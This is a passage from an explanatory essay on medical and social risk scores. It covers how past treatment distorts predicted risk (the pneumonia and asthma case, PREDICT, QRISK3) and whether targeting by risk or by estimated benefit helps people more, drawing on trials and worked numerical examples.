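### Pneumonia patients with asthma

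In the 1990s, a research project in Pittsburgh set out to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Pneumonia was sending over 900,000 Americans to hospital each year, at a cost of more than $3 billion, and people with mild cases would usually be more comfortable at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The researchers built eight models to predict who would die in hospital, using 46 facts recorded early in each stay, such as age, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma.

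The models predicted well. Of the roughly 30% of test patients whom each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1%. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a set of if-then rules that met that standard. The rules classed 1,521 test patients (35%) as low risk, and 15 of them died.

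Every patient in the data, including those in the test, had hospital care. If hospital care is the treatment, such records can show only E[Y(1) | X], the risk in hospital, while the decision to keep someone at home depends on E[Y(0) | X], the risk at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They ruled out testing this by sending patients home at random, because some severely ill people would have gone without hospital care. Instead, they suggested giving the model's advice to a random subset of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

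For patients with asthma, the assumption was probably false. The 1997 paper lists asthma among the inputs but does not report its effect on the predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had worked on the original project, reports that the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk.

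As an invented example, suppose 20% of asthma patients would die at home and 5% in intensive care, while 10% of other patients would die at home and 8% on an ordinary ward. A score trained on the hospital's records of patients who received this care would predict a 5% risk of death for asthma patients and 8% for the others. If the hospital followed the score, it would send the asthma patients home first, raising their risk of death by 15 percentage points, whereas sending the others home would raise theirs by only 2.

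Nobody knows how far the real figures differed, because the explanation came from the doctors' judgement and not from measurement. According to AAAS's summary of a talk on the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the pattern was "probably" real. They attributed it to intensive treatment and to people with asthma paying attention to their breathing and seeking help sooner. If early arrival explained much of the low death rate, patients with asthma might have kept some of that advantage even if they were treated at home. Hospital records alone could not separate the two explanations.

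### Why the researchers gave up their most accurate model

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A simple rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too. The team could have corrected that, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients. But Caruana and colleagues explain that the team worried because nobody could inspect a network for other patterns of the same kind. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that one weight by hand.

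Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care.

Reading a model this way catches only errors that look absurd. Doctors expect cancer to raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, and in the new model it did. If hospital care had prevented many deaths among cancer patients, the weight on cancer would be too small for a decision about home treatment, but it would still raise the predicted risk, so no doctor would question it. Correcting a weight by hand is also partly guesswork when the data include nobody who stayed at home. Deleting asthma from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem either, because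 wheezing and chronic lung disease remain and partly identify the same people.

Better data helped somewhat. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) studied 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. It also widened the outcome to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock, so a patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure no longer counted as having done well. But doctors had still chosen who went home, and the models used only facts available before that choice, so the models' predictions describe what happens under the doctors' usual admission decisions. Those decisions can vary from place to place. The original investigators chose Pittsburgh and Boston as study sites because earlier work suggested that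 the two areas managed patients differently.

### How much risk treatment hides

The gap between the two kinds of risk follows a simple formula. Let s again be the share of people who got the treatment, and let B be the average benefit to them, in percentage points of risk. Then

risk under current care = untreated risk − s · B.

Unlike the earlier blending formula, this holds even if hidden factors influenced who got treated, because B refers only to treated people. In the invented example, everyone with asthma had hospital care (s = 1), which lowered their risk by 15 percentage points, so an untreated risk of 20% appears in the records as 5%.

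The score therefore understates untreated risk most for people whom doctors treated often and successfully. A low risk under current care can mean that a person was never in much danger or that treatment kept them safe, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Doctors can safely withhold treatment only in the first case. Untreated risk could be calculated from the score if s and B were known. The share s is easy to count, but B is a causal effect, and estimating it takes a trial or strong assumptions.

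Developers usually handle past treatment by making it an input, by keeping only treated or only untreated people in the data, or by ignoring it. *The risks of risk assessment*, by van Geloven and colleagues, examines real scores built in each of these ways and finds that doctors can easily misread all of them.

### Making treatment an input

One remedy is to add treatment to the score's inputs, so that a doctor can enter a patient's details with and without the drug and compare the results. PREDICT, a New Zealand score for the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease developed from primary-care data on more than 400,000 people, allows this for blood-pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues made the comparison for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 3.5. Her predicted risk was 15% if she took blood-pressure drugs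 and 11% if she did not.

She should not stop taking her tablets. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who already have a medical reason to take them, such as a past diagnosis of hypertension, which PREDICT does not include as an input. Hypertension leads to both the prescription and heart disease, so people on the drugs fall ill more often even if the drugs help them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the medical reason for the treatment (its "indication") also affects the outcome.

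The difference between the two predictions mixes the drug's effect with this difference between people. Writing T = 1 for people who take the drug and T = 0 for those who don't,

Among people with the same features X, the difference in average outcome Y between the treated (T = 1) and the untreated (T = 0) is the average effect of treatment on the treated, plus the difference in average outcome the two groups would have had without treatment: E[Y | X, T = 1] − E[Y | X, T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, T = 1] + (E[Y(0) | X, T = 1] − E[Y(0) | X, T = 0]).

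The left side is the 4-point difference between 15% and 11%. The first term on the right is the drugs' effect on the people who take them, and the bracket is the gap in untreated risk between those people and people who don't take them. The score's output determines only the sum of these two terms. If the drugs lowered the takers' risk by 3 points, their untreated risk would be 18%, which is 7 points above the non-takers' 11%, and −3 + 7 gives the 4 points that PREDICT shows.

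Selection, meaning the way people got into the data, can also give a misleading answer, as confounding does. Several scores for patients with heart conditions use body mass index as an input and give obese patients a lower risk of death than other patients. Van Geloven and colleagues attribute this "obesity paradox" to selection. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have fallen ill for some other reason, such as a genetic fault, which may be deadlier.

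Suppose that people develop a heart condition only if they are obese or carry a dangerous gene, and that one person in ten carries the gene whatever their weight. Among people who are not obese, 40% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers die, and obesity adds 5 percentage points to anyone's risk. Every heart patient who is not obese must carry the gene, so 40% of them die. Only a tenth of obese patients carry it, so their death rate is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 15%, or 18%. Obesity appears to more than halve patients' risk of death because fewer obese patients carry the gene, but becoming obese would raise any patient's risk.

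A score can also hide the harm an exposure does when its inputs include conditions that the exposure causes. In a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, a model of deaths from COVID-19 gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. It therefore compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same lung health, and left out the harm that smoking does by damaging the lungs. This is called mediation, because lung disease lies on the path from smoking to death. The preprint by van Geloven and colleagues describes a second possible problem. People who have lung disease but never smoked are more likely to have a genetic weakness, which may also make COVID-19 more dangerous. The study's researchers had warned against interpreting the model causally, but policymakers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures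 to shield vulnerable people.

The PREDICT example also has a mediation problem, because it holds the woman's blood pressure at 120 with and without the drugs, even though the drugs work by lowering it. If she stopped taking them, her blood pressure would probably rise.

Switching a score's treatment input gives a valid estimate of a patient's risk under a different treatment only when the other inputs account for all confounding, the way people were selected into the data creates no false association, and none of the inputs is a consequence of the treatment. Developers normally choose inputs to make predictions more accurate, so a score would meet all these conditions only by luck. Seyedsalehi and colleagues, who defend ordinary prediction models, agree that doctors cannot get a patient's risk under a hypothetical treatment by changing an input.

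### Keeping only treated or only untreated people

Developers may instead try to estimate untreated risk by dropping everyone who took the treatment, but this does not remove the confounding. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that if PREDICT's developers had kept only people not taking blood-pressure drugs, the score would still have given the 75-year-old woman a risk of about 11%. That figure is the risk for women who resemble her on the recorded inputs but whom doctors saw no reason to treat. The approach works better with records from before a treatment existed, because doctors could not have selected anyone for it.

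Dropping people who start treatment later creates another error. Suppose 100 similar people begin without a drug, 10 have a heart attack in the first year, and 40 of the others start the drug in the third year. The first-year risk without the drug is 10%. Removing those 40 people leaves 10 heart attacks among 60 people, or 17%. The estimate is too high because only people who had gone the first two years without a heart attack could be removed. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

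Many developers do the reverse and study only people who had the treatment. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery and was developed using only patients who had surgery, but some people suggested using it to help decide whether to operate. Surgeons had presumably turned down some patients for reasons that the records don't capture, so the score may be wrong for the wider group of patients being considered for surgery. It also doesn't estimate what would happen without the operation.

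The practice is common for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, taking over the work of the lungs and sometimes the heart. A systematic review found 58 studies that developed or tested prognostic models for ECMO patients, and all 58 included only people who had received it. Yet the main stated aim of 11 of them was to inform the decision to start ECMO. A doctor may reasonably withhold ECMO if a patient's outlook is poor even with it, so a prognosis on the machine is useful for that decision. But the models can give that prognosis only for patients like those doctors already chose to treat with ECMO.

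The pneumonia project kept only treated people if we count hospital admission as the treatment. It ignored treatment if we count intensive care instead, because its data included both patients who received intensive care and patients who did not.

### Ignoring treatment

A developer who leaves treatment out entirely estimates risk under current care. QRISK3, the score behind England's 10% cut-off for statins, is close to this. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, fitted it to 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 from 981 general practices. They excluded anyone already taking a statin when they entered the study but ignored statins that people started later. Sperrin and colleagues use "treatment drop-in" to mean treatment that begins between the prediction and the outcome.

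Suppose a group of people have an untreated ten-year risk of 11%. Soon after entering the data, 40% of them start a statin, which removes a quarter of the risk, or 2.75 points, for those who take it. The group's average risk under current care is then 11 − 0.4 × 2.75, or 9.9%. A new patient like them falls below the cut-off, so the doctor has no default reason to offer the statin that helped lower the figure. If doctors stopped prescribing statins to such people, their risk would return to 11%.

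With these numbers the error is only about 1 point, so it would change the decision only for people near the cut-off. In the asthma example, treatment lowered the observed risk by 15 points because every patient got it and it worked very well. Ignoring treatment therefore does limited damage when few people start it or its effect is small. But doctors can't assume this for a particular patient, because the score doesn't show how many people started treatment or how well it worked.

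Ending each patient's follow-up at the first statin prescription would have introduced another bias. Doctors tend to prescribe statins to patients whose risk is rising, so the patients left in the data would be unusually healthy. Methods that correct for this are part of prediction under intervention, which estimates risk under a specified treatment option.

"Current care" is also hard to define. The QRISK3 data run from 1998 to 2015, so the score averages over 18 years of changing practice. QRISK first appeared in 2007, and QRISK scores probably prompted some of the later statin prescriptions. A doctor today cannot tell from the result how much statin treatment it assumes.

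A high risk under current care is also ambiguous. A doctor learns from it that similar patients did badly, but not whether more treatment would have helped them. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that more aggressive treatment, which a high risk seems to call for, is by definition not current care. The score therefore doesn't predict outcomes under it.

### When risk under current care is the right number

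Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply that some decisions need exactly this estimate of risk under usual treatment. A service may plan to keep treating everyone as usual and want to know who is likely to do badly anyway, so that it can offer them extra help. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the chance that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Researchers have tested it in British services for people with early psychosis. A high score can prompt staff to assess someone further, treat substance misuse, arrange more frequent appointments, offer psychological therapy or help with unstable housing.

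The formula above supports them when the extra help is new. If nobody in the records received that help, s is zero for it, and the risk under current care is also the risk without it. OxMIV fits this condition less closely, because some patients in the records had probably already had treatment for substance misuse or frequent appointments. Seyedsalehi and colleagues add the condition that the service using the score must treat people much as the services that supplied the data did.

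Researchers can use the same number in trials. A trial that adds a new drug to usual care needs enough participants who would have the outcome under usual care, and a score can help find them. Researchers can also make the analysis more precise by using the score to adjust for differences in participants' initial risk. In their preprint, van Geloven and colleagues accept two other uses, planning care and offering patients psychological support. None of these uses requires taking an existing treatment away from people because their scores are low.

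Seyedsalehi and colleagues disagree with van Geloven and colleagues less than it seems. They accept that choosing between treatment A, treatment B and no treatment requires a prediction for each option, and that ordinary methods don't provide one. But they go further in saying that people at high risk would benefit from additional interventions. They base this claim on an intervention's average effect across a whole population, so it holds only if people at high risk respond at least roughly as well as everyone else.

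## Do the people at highest risk benefit most from treatment?

A hospital can treat the wrong patients even if its score predicts the outcome that matters, rather than a proxy, and gets every patient's untreated risk exactly right. Untreated risk is the harm there is to prevent, and a treatment may prevent a lot of it, a little or none.

A drug cannot lower a 5% risk of a heart attack by more than 5 percentage points, so people at very low risk rarely have much to gain. This is the sensible idea behind risk-based targeting, which gives a scarce treatment to the people with the highest predicted risk. Benefit-based targeting instead gives it to the people with the largest estimated treatment effect. The two approaches can pick different people because someone at 90% risk may be too ill, or too far from finding a job, for the treatment to work.

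### When the two rankings agree

A person's benefit from treatment is the amount by which it lowers their untreated risk. Ranking people by untreated risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit if benefit depends only on untreated risk and always rises with it.

The simplest case is the one described earlier for statins, a constant relative risk. If treatment multiplies everyone's risk by r, the risk with treatment is rp and

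b = (1 − r) · p.

Benefit rises in a straight line with risk, so the two rankings agree.

Many statistical models assume something slightly different, a constant odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are p / (1 − p), so a 90% risk means odds of 9 to 1. If treatment multiplies everyone's odds by θ, then

b = p − θp / (1 − p + θp).

For a treatment that halves the odds (θ = 0.5), this simplifies to p(1 − p) / (2 − p). The table compares this benefit with that of a treatment that halves the risk. The last column subtracts 10 points for the harm the treatment does to everyone who gets it.

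| Untreated risk | Benefit if treatment halves the risk | Benefit if treatment halves the odds | Halved odds, minus a 10-point harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 4.7 points | −5.3 points |
| 30% | 15 points | 12.4 points | +2.4 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 16.7 points | +6.7 points |
| 70% | 35 points | 16.2 points | +6.2 points |
| 90% | 45 points | 8.2 points | −1.8 points |

At low risks the two treatments have almost the same effect. But halving odds of 9 to 1, a 90% risk, leaves odds of 4.5 to 1, which is still a risk of 82%, so the people at highest risk gain less than people at moderate risk. The benefit peaks at p = 1 / (1 + √θ), or 59% in this example. For any treatment that lowers the odds, the peak lies above 50%. Under a constant odds ratio, ranking people by risk therefore also ranks them by benefit as long as nobody's risk is above 50%. This is true of most people who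 get a heart score, but not of pupils likely to drop out or claimants likely to stay unemployed.

Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk*, analysed 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a heart attack trial that randomly assigned people to one of two clot-dissolving drugs, tPA or streptokinase. They predicted each patient's risk of death from six facts, such as age and blood pressure, and found that the advantage of tPA grew with that risk. A constant odds ratio described the pattern about as well as more flexible curves did. Because only about 7% of the patients died within 30 days, nearly all of them were presumably on the part of the curve where benefit rises with risk.

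However, the relative risk and the odds ratio can both vary from person to person. Suppose a drug removes a tenth of the risk for a person at 30% and half of it for a person at 10%. The first person's risk falls by 3 percentage points and the second's by 5. Rekkas and colleagues cite real treatments whose relative effect changes with risk. Metformin helps people with prediabetes relatively more if their risk is high, while vitamin A helps premature infants relatively more if their risk of a chronic lung disease is low. When the relative effect shrinks as risk rises, people at higher risk may benefit no more than people at lower risk, or may benefit less, even if everyone's risk is far below 50%.

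### What a fixed harm changes

Most treatments have side effects, and people can suffer them whether or not they would have had the outcome without treatment. For example, intensive blood pressure treatment led to more episodes of acute kidney injury in two large trials, according to *Assessment of Risk of Harm Associated With Intensive Blood Pressure Management*. If the harm per treated person is h, measured on the same scale as the benefit b, the net benefit is b − h.

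If the relative risk r and the harm h are the same for everyone, treatment has a negative net benefit for people whose untreated risk is below h / (1 − r). For example, a drug that removes a quarter of the risk and does 2 percentage points of harm does more harm than good for people whose untreated risk is below 8%. This is the usual argument for a cut-off, and it is correct under these assumptions.

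With a constant odds ratio, net benefit can be negative at both low and high risk. The treatment in the last column of the table harms people whose risk is below 23% or above 87%. If a hospital has few places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, it could treat only people whom the treatment makes worse off. Raising the cut-off would not help, because the hospital also needs an upper limit. If the sickest patients also tolerate the treatment worst, as frail people often do with surgery, the upper limit should be even lower.

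### Reminders for students

The students least likely to apply for financial aid would seem to need a reminder most. American students have to renew their application for federal aid, the FAFSA, every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen community-college students who had not yet renewed. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analysed the results for 25,167 students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

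The researchers then asked which half of the 2017 students the university should have reminded if it could remind only half. They used the students who got no extra reminders to predict each student's chance of applying without them. Because the extra reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate how many students would have applied under any rule for choosing whom to remind.

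| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 50% |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | less than a third |
| Largest effects, estimated from many student characteristics | about 68% |
| Largest effects, assuming a constant odds ratio | about 75% |

Risk-based targeting did worse than choosing students at random. The best rule assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number, so it gave first priority to students with intermediate chances of applying and lowest priority to those least likely to apply. Its lead over the more elaborate method is less certain because the two confidence intervals overlap (67–84% and 60–77%). Starting with the students most likely to apply also worked well, and for large groups it beat the more elaborate method.

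Athey and colleagues think that a weak nudge works best on students who are already close to applying. Enrolment data support this, since the reminders had less effect on students who had already dropped out, even though those students could still apply.

Choosing whom to remind mattered little here. Reminders cost little, and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so the university could simply remind everyone. These students might also benefit more from a different kind of help. If an adviser sat down with students to fill in the form, the ranking of who benefits most might change, because it is specific to the treatment.

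### A letter to the unemployed

A US federal programme set up in 1993 requires states to score unemployed people on how likely they are to use up their benefits. The highest scorers must attend job-search services or training to keep their payments. In Kentucky, scores ran from 1 to 20, and each local office filled its places from the highest score down. When an office had too few places for everyone with the last score it reached, a lottery decided who got them. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) compares the 1,236 people assigned to services by lottery with the 745 who were not.

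On average, people with a place in the programme spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits and earned about $1,050 more in the following year, though errors in the records may exaggerate the first figure somewhat. If the score picked the people who benefit most, the effects should grow towards the bottom of this table.

| Score | Weeks on benefits | Benefits paid | Earnings in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
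| 6–13 | −2.2 | −$270 | +$940 |
| 14–15 | −1.9 | −$14 | −$1,257 |
| 16 | −3.1 | −$466 | +$4,176 |
| 17–19 | −1.9 | +$182 | +$690 |

The effects don't rise steadily with risk. Only the earnings effects differ between rows by more than chance would easily explain, and those go up and down from row to row. Each row is based on a few hundred people, and the effects measured in weeks have a margin of error of about two weeks either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate trend. The results don't support the programme's assumption, but they don't prove the opposite.

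Black and colleagues also ranked the people in each group by time on benefits and compared those with the same rank. The programme had its largest effects in the middle half of the ranking, and very little effect on people who would otherwise have used up all or nearly all of their benefits. This comparison assumes that the programme does not change people's ranks.

The timing of exits from the benefit rolls suggests why. Claimants learned of the requirement by letter, and about 13% of those with a place left the rolls after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the others. Most had not yet received any services. The letter seems to have prompted people who could find work quickly and did not want to attend to leave, and people with poor job prospects could not do the same.

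States still profile unemployment claimants. A 2026 document from the Alabama Department of Labor reports that the state's 2023 profiling model shortened unemployment by about half a week, based on 16,305 participants and a matched comparison group. This is an average effect, so it doesn't show whether the claimants at highest risk benefited most.

### Customers who are about to leave

Companies use the same logic when they offer discounts to the customers most likely to cancel. In *Retention Futility* (2018), the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza tested it using field experiments that included data from a wireless company. Ascarza compared ranking customers by "risk", the chance that they would leave, with ranking them by "lift", how much an offer would lower that chance. *Retention Futility* concludes that lift is the better guide, according to the American Marketing Association's 2019 award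 notice for the paper. Athey and colleagues describe the gap between the two approaches as considerable and report that later marketing studies had similar findings.

A retention campaign can also backfire. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of customers who got no recommendation, so the average benefit was about −4 percentage points. Perhaps the offer prompted people to reconsider a contract they had stopped thinking about. Even a perfect forecast of who would leave could not have shown the company that its recommendations would drive customers away.

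### Blood pressure

*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) pooled two trials that had randomly assigned 10,672 people to a target for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of either below 120 or below 140. It estimated how much the lower target would reduce each person's chance of a cardiovascular event within three years. It then compared two rules for giving intensive treatment, one that treated everyone with a positive estimated benefit and one that treated everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more. The average benefit was 9.36 percentage points under the first rule and 1.65 under the second.

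The direction of this result is believable, but its size is not. Inoue and colleagues also estimate that 78.9% of the people at 130 or above benefited. If those people gained 9.36 points on average, the remaining 21.1% would have to lose an average of about 27 points for the whole group to average 1.65. Intensive treatment is very unlikely to cause that many cardiovascular events in three years. *The High-benefit Approach*, a later account of the work, notes that the original analysis of one of the trials found no significant differences in effect between demographic groups.

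The regressional form of Goodhart's law may explain part of the excess, because choosing people with high estimated benefits also favors people whose benefits were overestimated. Researchers will overstate the gain unless they measure it in people whose data were not used to make the estimates.

The comparison also doesn't quite test risk scores, because blood pressure is only one part of cardiovascular risk. A 75-year-old smoker with a systolic pressure of 125 may well be in more danger than a healthy 50-year-old at 135. A rule based on predicted risk might have done better than the rule based on blood pressure alone. Inoue and colleagues say that their approach still needs validation.

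### Five trials and a narrower claim

Each of these studies covers one kind of treatment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses data from five randomised trials to examine whether the people at highest risk benefit most. The treatments were large grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee.

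Their preprint concluded that risk-based targeting is "almost always inferior" to targeting based on estimates of treatment effects, even biased ones. They created the bias by deleting up to 40% of the data, removing treated people who seemed to have gained the most and untreated people who seemed to have the least to gain.

Sharma and Wilder (2025) make a more limited claim in the version they published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the realistic one of their two analyses, a model has to predict each person's benefit from characteristics that the trial recorded before treatment. In that analysis, benefit-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only for small classes. For job training it looked better, but the margins of error overlapped. For the grants and the licorice solution, risk-based targeting did at least as well at every level of bias in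 the paper's table.

In the other analysis, the researchers gave the benefit-based rule part of each person's actual outcome, to imitate a much more accurate model. The rule then performed better in all five trials when the data were unbiased, and it usually still did as they added bias. The preprint's strong claim appears to rest on this kind of analysis, since its detailed results for job training and acupuncture reappear unchanged in the 2025 paper, where they are labeled as using observed outcomes.

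Even as a simulation of a better model, this analysis overstates how well such a model would do. The rule ranks people by their predicted benefit plus a correction based on the gap between their actual and predicted outcomes. A treated child who happened to have a good day at the test therefore looks like one who gained a lot from a small class, although no model could predict that luck in advance.

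The five trials also give risk-based targeting some support. In four of them, the estimated benefit tended to rise with untreated risk, and in the fifth, on job training, it was flat. The margins of error were wide in all five, but Sharma and Wilder conclude that risk-based targeting tends to do better than a lottery. The New York students are a counterexample, so the same may not hold for a new treatment.

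### Why a risk score can be the better choice

Whether to rank by risk or by estimated benefit depends on which ranking comes closer to the real one. If the score and the real benefit both follow bell curves, the average benefit among the people treated is

average benefit of everyone + i · ρ · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the real benefit, ρ is the correlation between the score and the real benefit, and i depends only on the share of people treated (it is 0.8 for half of them). Suppose a treatment lowers risk by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Treating half the people at random achieves 5 points per person treated, and a perfect ranking achieves 7.4. A risk score with a correlation of 0.5 achieves 6.2. An estimate of benefit so noisy that its correlation is only 0.2 achieves 5.5, even though it aims at the right quantity. If the correlation between risk and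 benefit is negative, as it seems to have been for the students, ranking by risk is worse than a lottery.

Estimates of benefit are often that noisy. The 2017 reminder experiment, with 25,167 students, measured the average effect with a standard error of 0.6 points. The standard error doubles to 1.2 points for the difference in effect between two halves of the students, because each half contains fewer students and both estimates have errors. Sharma and Wilder kept 796 families from the Indian trial after removing incomplete records. With that many participants and a yes-or-no outcome similar to the reminder experiment's, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points, which is larger than the entire effect of the reminders. A score for individuals has to compare many groups that are smaller than these halves.

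Untreated risk is much easier to predict than benefit, at least for a new programme. An agency can estimate risk from existing records, but not benefit, because nobody in them has had the treatment yet. Some agencies also object to trials, because people in need would have to go without help while the trial runs.

An agency can use both predicted risk and estimated benefit. The best rule for the students started from predicted risk and used the experiment to estimate how benefit varied with it. Estimating that one relationship takes far less data than estimating a separate effect for every combination of characteristics. Liu and colleagues, whose example is supervised release in Cook County, ask agencies to at least investigate how risk and benefit are related before using one in place of the other.

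### Putting the worst-off first

So far the aim has been to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, but an agency may reasonably think that helping someone who is badly off matters more than giving the same help to someone who is doing well. Many people hold this view, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Such an agency can multiply each person's benefit by a weight that grows with how badly off they are, and treat the people for whom the product is largest. If the weights are equal, this is the same as benefit-based targeting. The more steeply they rise, the closer it comes to treating the worst-off first.

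In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) measured how much smaller the gains from aid are when the most deprived households in rural Kenya get priority. The charity GiveDirectly gave poor households in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 each, roughly nine months' spending for an average household. Using data on 4,749 households, the researchers predicted how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would add. They then compared the most deprived half with the half that gained most, though the two halves overlap. Without the money, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most, but the effect on household consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most.

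If a planner had to choose one half, the deprived half would be the better choice only if an extra shilling there counted for more than 1.64 times as much as in the other half. Under the common assumption that the value of extra consumption is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes, an extra shilling counts for about 1.8 times as much to someone who consumes 45% less. By this rough calculation, the deprived half is the slightly better choice.

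A planner who can pick individual households does better by considering both how deprived they are and how much they would gain. Haushofer and colleagues find that, across a conventional range of preferences, such a planner selects at least as many of the households that gain most as of the most deprived households. In the 2022 version of the paper, they concluded that targeting on deprivation alone is generally unattractive even for a planner with highly redistributive preferences. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* (2025), they add an exception for preferences that are "extremely redistributive".

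The result also depends on the outcome measured. More deprived households gained more on an index of food security. The researchers attribute this to the index measuring food per person, since the same sum buys more per person in a small household. The trade-off returned when the outcome was total food consumption.

Sharma and Wilder ran a similar test on their five trials. Where targeting by benefit worked at all, targeting by risk usually did better only if people at the 75th percentile of risk counted at least 4.5 times as much as people at the 25th. They accept that the test is limited because it assumes that only outcomes matter. Someone may instead believe that people in great need have a claim to help, even if others would gain more from it.

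A good argument supports that view. Haushofer and colleagues point out that whatever keeps a household from making use of a grant, such as a lack of skills or of access to markets, may be part of the reason it is poor. If an agency ranks people by how much they would benefit, those obstacles count against them a second time. Groups that face discrimination could be ranked last for every program because they would supposedly gain less.

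But people with a claim to help need a treatment that works for them. The Kentucky claimants with the worst prospects got a letter that threatened their payments and seems to have done little to shorten their time on benefits, so giving them priority for it didn't help them. If need comes first and a treatment does little for the people in need, it is better to look for one that works for them. Athey and colleagues suggest using estimates of benefit to find the groups that the current programme fails and design a better one for them. Haushofer and colleagues similarly propose giving cash to the households that can use it best while other programmes remove the obstacles that the poorest face.

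The moral argument also applies only when a high score means someone is badly off. A customer who is likely to cancel a phone contract has no special claim to a discount, and a student who is unlikely to renew a grant application may have left college for a good job. An agency that wants to help the worst-off first has to measure how badly off people are, and the risk of a single outcome may be a poor proxy.

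## How can a score harm patients and still look accurate?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score can harm patients in a way that makes its AUC rise. If a score leads a hospital to withhold a treatment from the patients it would help, checking whether the score still predicts well can therefore mislead the hospital. American and European medicines regulators mostly have this kind of check in mind for monitoring medical AI.

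### Radiotherapy for the wrong tumours

Their example is an imaginary cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise centres to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival, because the side effects seem easier to justify for them. Researchers use the centre's records to build a score that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these were the patients who benefited, because radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. The patients it still treats get only the side effects.

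Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 70% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. The score predicts survival of 70% and 50%, because those were the rates in the centre's records when it treated everyone. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, which means only those with slow tumours. Survival among patients with fast tumours drops to 30%, and the total number of survivors falls from 120 to 100.

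Yet the score now ranks patients better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a score takes only two values, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Under the old policy, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours (58%) and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones (63%), so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, both shares are 70 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.70.

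The centre wanted to give less radiotherapy, so it is fair to compare the score with other ways of treating half the patients.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, everyone | AUC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only (the new policy) | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Half of each group, by lottery | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
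| Fast tumours only | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |

The score has its highest AUC under the policy with the fewest survivors. Choosing patients by lottery would have led to half as many lives lost, and treating only fast-growing tumours would have halved the amount of radiotherapy with no lives lost.

### What "self-fulfilling" and "harmful" mean

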